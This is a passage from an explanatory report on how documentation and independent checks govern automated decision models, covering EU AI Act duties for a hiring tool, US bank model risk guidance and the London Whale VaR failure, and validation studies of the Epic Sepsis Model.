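- **Intervene or stop the system.** She can halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The provider must make these things possible. It can train a recruiter to recognise automation bias, but awareness of a bias does not remove it, and experiments on overseers give mixed results at best. The Act adds a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, but not for hiring tools. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

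Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. The declared 55% therefore limits how employers use the tool only when the provider attaches a condition, in this case that they must not reject people with long career breaks because of their score. Article 26 obliges employers to follow the instructions, so an employer that ignores the condition breaks the law. If the provider gives only the figure, the employer has to work out for itself what 55% means for its hiring.

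The employer can also compare its own results with the declared figure. Suppose a recruiter reads a random sample of applications without seeing the scores and finds 50 qualified people, of whom the tool had recommended 30, or 60%, against a declared 80%. If the tool really found 80% of qualified applicants, a result this low would occur in only about one sample in a thousand, so the employer has good reason to think that the tool works less well on its applicants. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. But the article doesn't prescribe such sampling, so an employer whose instructions don't mention it may never find out that the tool falls short of the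 declared figure.

By the time the recruiter overrides the tool, she and others are relying on several documents:

| Fact | Where it comes from | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at a few large firms labelled the training data | Technical file | Authorities |
| The provider set the 75% threshold before testing | Risk management records in the technical file | Authorities |
| The tool finds 80% of qualified applicants, but 55% of those with long career breaks | Technical file and instructions for use | Authorities, employer |
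| A recruiter must read every application with a long career break | Instructions for use | Employer, recruiter |
| The tool gave this applicant 58 points | Screen and logs | Recruiter, employer |
| The recruiter invited her anyway | Logs, if the provider designed them to record it | Employer, investigators |

### What the employer owes the recruiter and the applicant

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Polish employment advisers had the formal power to change a result, but Article 26 requires much more than that. It does not list time as a requirement. "Support" may cover it, but the article also leaves employers free to organise their own resources. No provision clearly forbids giving a recruiter 300 applications to clear in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves her 48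 seconds for each if she takes no break.

The 2026 amendment softened the Act's more general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems has not changed.

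Whether employers will be ready is uncertain. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant describes deployers who think evidence of compliance is the vendor's job. They read the provider's duties but overlook their own, which include showing how they use, monitor and log each system. The article was published before the postponement by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It reflects one practitioner's experience, but the mistake is easy to make because the employer's duties depend heavily on the provider's documents.

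Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that hires with the tool would have to describe who might suffer harm, how its staff will oversee the tool and what it will do if things go wrong. It would draw on the provider's instructions for much of this and send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. An ordinary private employer using the same tool has no such duty. The amendment lets deployers refer to parts of a data protection assessment they have already written. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the requirement is a minimum and that member states may demand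 stricter scrutiny from public bodies. Member states cannot make the provider's duties stricter, because these are the same throughout the EU so that products can circulate freely.

The employer must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If it rejects her on the basis of the system's output and she believes this has harmed her fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer can tell her that she scored 58 and that a recruiter confirmed the rejection, but it may be unable to tell her why she scored 58 unless the provider built in a way to explain scores.

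*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A commentary published by the research group AlgoSoc predicts that the right to explanation will have limited effect, partly because data protection law already contains a similar right and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides it.

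The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can invoke the right before then. If a court disagreed, the company would have to explain its decisions before its supplier had any duty to provide instructions for use.

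### Who checks

For most systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, the provider assesses its own system by comparing its documentation with the requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity. According to the recitals in EUR-Lex, outside assessors, known as notified bodies, currently assess only the biometric systems on the list. Products in Annex I go through the usual procedure for their sector, which for many medical devices includes assessment by a notified body. The Commission can lift individual duties for these products where the sector's own law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify which.

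A company that chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the remaining risk acceptable is unlikely to fail its own system, but its assessment isn't final. A market surveillance authority can demand the technical file, the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers of most high-risk systems must also publish their instructions for use in the EU database, so a journalist or competitor could compare the declared accuracy with their own tests. Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool would also have caused long delays. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it reported that member states were late in designating both authorities and assessment bodies.

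These are reasonable answers, but they depend on somebody having a reason to look. A rejected applicant is unlikely to know that the tool misses 45% of qualified people like her. An equality body might notice a pattern in complaints. Under the amended Act, it can obtain the provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, and it can still approach the company directly where other laws give it that power. For many tools, then, the first outsider to open the file may do so after the harm has occurred. The file can still help an investigator establish what the provider knew, but that is closer to accountability than to oversight.

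The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems where the same corporate group makes both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and require the company to preserve its records. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

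### Vague wording and missing standards

These articles rely heavily on the word "appropriate", applying it to accuracy, thresholds, transparency and oversight. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity, which had previously attracted little research. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. Providers may therefore not know how to prove that they have met the requirements.

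The AI Act covers AI used in lifts, lending and hiring, so general wording is hard to avoid. An 80% detection rate might be acceptable for a hiring tool whose recommendations a recruiter reviews but disastrous for a sensor that stops lift doors from crushing people. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Providers are not required to follow a standard, but authorities presume that those who do meet the requirements it covers.

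The standards for high-risk AI are late. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, this delay and slow preparations in member states made the burden on companies heavier than expected, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. The duties will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has already drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

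Even good standards will settle only part of the question. They can specify how to measure a detection rate, how large the sample should be and how to report results for different groups. But engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide whether it is fair for an employer to use a tool that finds 86% of qualified applicants without a career break and 55% of those with one.

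Researchers and engineers have tried to turn the Act's articles into concrete checks. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, breaks the article down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The appliedAI Institute used a working example to link ordinary engineering practices to individual paragraphs of the Act. For example, packaging software with everything it needs to run helps it behave the same way on every computer, which supports the requirement of consistent performance.

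Such checks take little effort, and two auditors would usually reach the same answer. They work best for establishing that a document or practice exists. The hiring tool would pass the question on accuracy once its provider wrote down the 55%, and it would also pass with 25%. The interaction record proposed for Article 12 comes closer to testing oversight, because it would show what the recruiter did. An auditor could count how often she opened an application before accepting its score, or check whether she read the ones the instructions told her to.

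### Cost and the simplified file

Companies also object to the expense. A provider has to pay for testing, documentation, a quality management system and years of monitoring, and the cost weighs most on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread it over. According to the amendment's recitals, the burden has been heavier than expected, but they give no figure. Some of the money pays for things a careful developer would want anyway, such as test results for different groups of applicants and a record of changes between versions. No provider has had to comply yet, so it is hard to say how much of the cost is pure paperwork.

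The amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 employees, supply the contents of Annex IV in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. These firms still have to cover every heading and demonstrate that their systems comply. But a start-up's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's, and a short form may have no room for the table that shows which applicants the tool overlooks.

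## Bank models and the documents written for independent validators

The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own work. In April 2011, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks that people with no stake in a model's approval should check it. These validators have to start from the developer's documents, so the regulators also said the documents should let someone unfamiliar with the model learn how it operates, what its limits are and which assumptions it depends on.

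The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, defines a model as a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to work out how much capital they need. The regulators were blunter than WHO about the need for documentation: "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective."

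### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a small firm will default on a loan within a year. The developer should begin the file with the model's purpose, then explain the theory and the data, report the tests and identify situations where the model performs poorly. If the developer had few records of farms and used records of food shops as a stand-in, the developer has to disclose and justify that choice in the file.

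The validator reads the model's documentation and then runs her own tests. She compares the method with alternatives and changes the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If raising a firm's annual sales from $500,000 to $505,000 moves its estimated chance of default from 2% to 6%, the model is unstable. She also tries extreme values to find out where the model stops working.

Under the 2011 guidance, if a validator finds significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints until they are fixed. If the model is unreliable for farms, for example, the bank can use it only for other firms. The bank then records the restriction in its model inventory, and risk-control staff have the authority to enforce it.

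After the launch, the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened. For 5,000 loans with an average estimated risk of 2%, it should expect about 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 81 and 119. If there are 130, the bank should investigate. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the defaults were not independent.

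The regulators also wanted banks to study overrides, which are useful evidence about the model as well as the staff. If loan officers approve 300 firms that the model gave a 6% chance of default, about 18 should default. If only three do, the officers are using information that the model lacks, and the model probably needs rebuilding. The bank should review every model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change.

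### Why the validator is a better reader

The regulators called this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. To judge influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases where a bank changed a model because of validation. This is a good test, because if a validation team has never changed anything, either the models it reviewed needed no changes or the team has no power.

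Unlike a loan officer meeting with an applicant, a validator can spend weeks on one model, read all of its documentation, question the developer and rerun the tests.

The regulators also warned in their guidance that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A trader will complain about a model that overstates her risk, because it restricts what she can buy, but she has little reason to complain about one that understates it. Developers know the model well and may not see why anyone should spend time documenting it, so the regulators told banks to reward good documentation.

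Models from outside vendors are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code secret. A bank can still vary the inputs, compare the outputs with another model's and track results on its own customers. But the regulators also expected the bank to obtain test results and information about the model's known limitations and the data behind it.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), where Bruno Iksil, who worked in London, made bets so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. The case is a hard test of the 2011 approach because JPMorgan already had a specialist group that reviewed new models before the bank used them.

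The model was an ordinary statistical one, not modern AI. It calculated value at risk (VaR), which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on only one trading day in 20. Executives set limits on VaR to stop traders from taking too much risk.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. The CIO's analysts thought the existing model overstated the risk. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office hurried in a new model at the end of the month, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach and let the traders take on more risk. From January to March, the office's synthetic credit portfolio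 roughly tripled in face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013 that staff calculated the VaR in spreadsheets, copying data by hand from one to another. The bank's reviewers described this process as error-prone but approved the model. Their approval came with a plan for the CIO to automate the calculation, but the CIO never did so, and nobody checked. The task force also found that the CIO had pressed for quick approval.

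After the losses came to light, the bank found that a spreadsheet formula divided the change in an estimated default rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result was 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%. The task force thought this mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. It is less clear how much of the drop came from the mistake and how much from the new model's design.

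The reviewers had tested the model against actual profits and losses, but only for some of the trading days in a two-month period. A test that short can easily miss an error of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model reports half the true VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over a year of 250 trading days, that means about 51 such days instead of 12 or 13, which would be hard to overlook. Over 20 days, it means about four instead of one, with a 39% chance of three or fewer, which a reviewer could attribute to bad luck.

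### Which steps failed

The weakest steps were testing the claims and setting limits on use. The 2011 guidance had already warned that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to error, and had advised banks to run the old and new versions of a model side by side against actual results. JPMorgan's reviewers did not compare the two models' results before approving the new one. They attached a condition to their approval, but nobody enforced it. They could have refused to let the CIO use the model before automating the calculation.

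The modeller intended one formula but the spreadsheet used another, so documentation that accurately described his intentions would still have been wrong about the model the bank was running. A validator can catch this kind of error only by checking the calculation itself or by building her own version and comparing the results.

Lack of understanding explains much less, because the reviewers understood that manual copying was risky and wrote it down. The model was also less opaque than a large neural network, since a specialist could have checked the formula with a calculator. That makes the case more worrying for AI, because the reviewers missed an error far easier to find than most faults in a neural network.

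The bank also failed to act on the information it had, which limits how much of the loss can be blamed on the VaR model. Another of its risk measures showed that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, but Senate investigators found that a CIO risk manager had dismissed the figure as "garbage". When the portfolio reached about 270% of another set of limits, the head of the office, Ina Drew, agreed to raise them. Managers might have responded to correct VaR figures in the same way. JPMorgan Chase admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that its scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

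Outsiders had even less information. The results that JPMorgan published in April 2012 gave an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO and did not mention the new model. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. It argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it had no model change to disclose because it had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report, according to *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a news report reposted by the campaign group Better Markets. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

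The case shows that a qualified reader and a written record are not always enough. But one disaster can't show that independent validation fails in general. Banks rarely announce that a validator stopped a bad model, so the public hears mostly about the failures.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps the idea of effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and influence, but is much less demanding in other respects.

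| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", with no test of who must be able to understand it |
| Use before validation | Only if validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, and with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with attention to limits and controls |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
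| Validators | Generally people who neither developed nor use the model | Independent enough to be objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank doesn't comply | Regulators expected banks to bring their policies into line | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

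The regulators justified the change by pointing to 15 years of experience and feedback from the industry. Their case is reasonable, because models differ greatly in risk and a bank that validates a minor marketing model as thoroughly as its main credit model wastes its experts' time. Even before the revision, the OCC had told small banks that they did not have to validate models annually, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text also suits machine learning better in one respect, because it allows validators to rely on comparisons with other models or on measures of how a model uses its inputs when checking its theory is impractical.

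Dropping the documentation test is harder to defend. The test was easy to apply, because a bank could hand the file to a competent stranger and see whether she understood the model. The 2026 guidance describes documentation in one short paragraph as helpful for continuity and for tracking and fixing problems. The regulators no longer claim that model risk management is ineffective without documentation.

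The exception for urgent needs is also risky. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office surely saw getting back under its risk limit in January 2012 as an urgent business need. The new guidance calls for restrictions or closer monitoring when a bank uses a model early, but JPMorgan's plan to automate the spreadsheets was a similar safeguard, and nobody followed up on it.

Regulators can still act, but only if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An OCC bulletin (2026) reports that the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule in August defining that term. An examiner who finds an unreadable model file can therefore no longer criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance.

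British regulators have kept validation more prominent. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024, and one of its five principles covers independent validation. The regulator also expects banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework, which could give validators someone powerful to raise their objections with.

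### Generative AI

The 2026 US guidance covers machine-learning models that predict defaults or flag fraud. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk policies. They also planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

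In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI systems. Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers software far more ordinary than the term suggests. The OCC (2026) lists 16 areas to consider, including documentation, testing, human control and independent challenge. It recommends that examiners focus on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

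Examiners may use the OCC's supervisory framework to decide what to ask, but it sets no expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's position that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative AI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work, partly because these systems can give different answers to the same question and vendors may update them continuously. A validator who approved a language model in March may find a different one in use in April, so she needs the vendor to tell her what changed.

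State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they can use despite the gap in the federal guidance. They can ask for a vendor's test results or a record of updates. But the federal guidance covers only the statistical model that scores a loan application, not the language model that summarises the same application for the loan officer.

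## A sepsis alert whose published accuracy did not hold up

JPMorgan's reviewers tested a new model too briefly before the bank relied on it. Hundreds of American hospitals took a similar risk with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. When researchers at one university hospital tested the model thoroughly, it was much worse at identifying these patients than its developer had reported.

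Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves the odds of survival. Many US hospitals keep their patient records in software made by Epic Systems. Those records already include each patient's temperature, blood results and drugs, so Epic could add a program that reads them and alerts staff to possible sepsis.

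### What Epic disclosed

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. The first version used penalised logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. The penalty keeps the weights small so the model doesn't fit quirks in its training data. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

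Epic gave customers an information sheet on the model's performance and suggested setting the alert to go off at a score between 5 and 8. It told MedCity News (2021) that hospital administrators could also see the full formula and its inputs. Customers therefore knew more about this model than banks often know about one they buy from a vendor. But the sheet was confidential, Epic did not name the three health systems, and federal disclosure rules for such tools did not yet exist.

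Epic's public claims were about lives saved. Epic (2019) reported on its website that Lee Health, a Florida health system, had reduced sepsis deaths by 20% since 2015 with the help of a predictive model. Lee Health's staff also used a detailed treatment checklist, so the model may account for only part of the reduction.

### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a licence for the model. He found that nobody had independently validated it there. In June 2021 he, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the kind of test that WHO's working group later recommended.

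The team compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It also counted if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis and showed two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

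The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), but the Michigan team found 0.63.

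The AUC describes how well the model ranks patients, not how many it classifies correctly. Tech Brew (2021) misread it when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time".

### What an alert at 6 meant

The AUC also doesn't show how many alerts staff would get, which depends on the cut-off. The Michigan team used a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range. Scores reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis.

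| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552 sepsis cases), and positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged cases). Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which doesn't fit these counts.) An alert raised the chance that a patient had sepsis from 7% to only 12%.

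Even this assumes that staff respond to only one alert per patient. If they checked the patient every time the score passed the cut-off, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. A doctor told MedCity News that warnings appeared two or three times a day and that nurses worried they were failing their patients. One alert was for a man whose lung disease made him breathless and made his heart race.

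Raising the cut-off removes alerts, so sensitivity can only fall or stay the same. Positive predictive value usually rises, because patients with higher scores are more likely to be ill. If a higher cut-off had left 3,000 alerts at Michigan, 500 of them correct, sensitivity would have fallen to 20% and positive predictive value would have risen to 17%. If a lower cut-off had produced 12,000 alerts, 1,200 of them correct, sensitivity would have risen to 47% and positive predictive value would have fallen to 10%.

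A higher cut-off also delays the warning, since a patient's score takes longer to reach it. In a 2023 study that EHRIntelligence summarised, Schertz and colleagues tried cut-offs of 8 to 10. The model raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and clinicians had typically acted on their own suspicion one to two hours before the alert.

### Why a cut-off may not suit another hospital

One reason is that the share of patients with sepsis varies, as with the wrist X-ray tool at the walk-in clinic. At Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, positive predictive value would be about 4% if 2% of patients had sepsis and about 30% if 18% did.

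In practice, sensitivity and specificity change too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This makes sense because a very ill patient without sepsis can look much like one who has it. A higher rate of sepsis makes each alert more likely to be right, but the sicker patients at those hospitals may make the model worse at telling who has sepsis.

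Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, used the same cut-off of 6 in two county emergency departments in Texas. About 31% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan. But sensitivity was 14.7% when they counted alerts within a six-hour window. The Texas and Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so differences between the hospitals don't explain all of the contrast.

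### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that each health system must set its own thresholds and tune the model before using it.

The advice to tune is sound, but the objection is weak. Epic itself recommended cut-offs from 5 to 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts. The AUC also covers every possible cut-off, so choosing a different one could not have raised it above 0.63. Some hospitals saw benefits only after refining the model for at least a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, which also reports that Epic gave financial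 incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms.

Epic's better argument was that doctors recognise many cases anyway, so the model should be judged on the ones they miss. The Michigan team had found 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. That could justify the alerts if checking a patient takes two minutes, but they help little if staff have learned to ignore them. The model also missed about 680 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics.

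The company also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Another study, by Cull and colleagues, found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. Both results are encouraging, but Cull's team compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alert led staff to diagnose more cases of mild sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alert prevented no deaths.

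### What counts as sepsis, and when

The two sides mostly disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict. Epic had trained it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. But in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the difference lay in the definition and timing of sepsis.

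*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, supports him. The researchers, one of whom worked for Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals and identified sepsis from billing codes. The model had an AUC of 0.73, close to Epic's range, and beat the hospitals' existing warning score. At a cut-off of 5, it had a sensitivity of 66% and a positive predictive value of 44%.

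But they also reported that the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after staff had first taken blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. For many patients, then, staff would already have suspected sepsis by the time of the alert. Anyone deciding whether to buy the model could have read this finding two years before the Michigan study.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing mattered. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

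| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity at 6 | Positive predictive value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that point and before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who ordered them because she suspected sepsis could raise the score, and the model would then be credited with predicting what she already suspected. Some of the decline may instead be because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Still, a developer could truthfully report 0.87 on an information sheet for a model that gave doctors no useful early warning.

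Epic's documentation was useful because it gave the Michigan team a figure to test and a range of cut-offs to try. But the figure was based on billed cases at three other health systems, so the team could not have learned from it that the AUC would be 0.63 for Michigan's own patients under a clinical definition of sepsis. Singh pointed out that the developer alone decides what to test and report in such documentation. He and his colleagues also tested the Deterioration Index, another Epic model, and found it as effective as Epic claimed. A hospital comparing only Epic's claims for the two models could not have known which claim would prove accurate.

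### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The new version uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

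In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had each trained it locally. Singh was also on this team. To compare the health systems, the researchers looked for the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
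|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were about right. The new version beat the old one at every site, and it remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before staff suspected sepsis. But no single cut-off would have worked everywhere. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

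Two features of the study may make the model look more accurate than it is. Staff could see its alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and hospitals have to treat such patients without the model's help.

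In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked the model against three definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The software hid the scores from staff, so they could not have influenced the results. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Under Sepsis-3, the cut-off that gave the best balance was 9 overall but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even hospitals that train the model on their own data may therefore need more than one cut-off.

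Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at Tufts Medicine without local training. Using each patient's highest score, as most researchers do, they found an AUC of 0.86. When they instead tested at every hour of the stay whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. At the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the first method gave six false alerts for each true one, and the second gave 24. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since she has to decide about each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

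By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

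## The US requirement for medical AI model cards and its repeal

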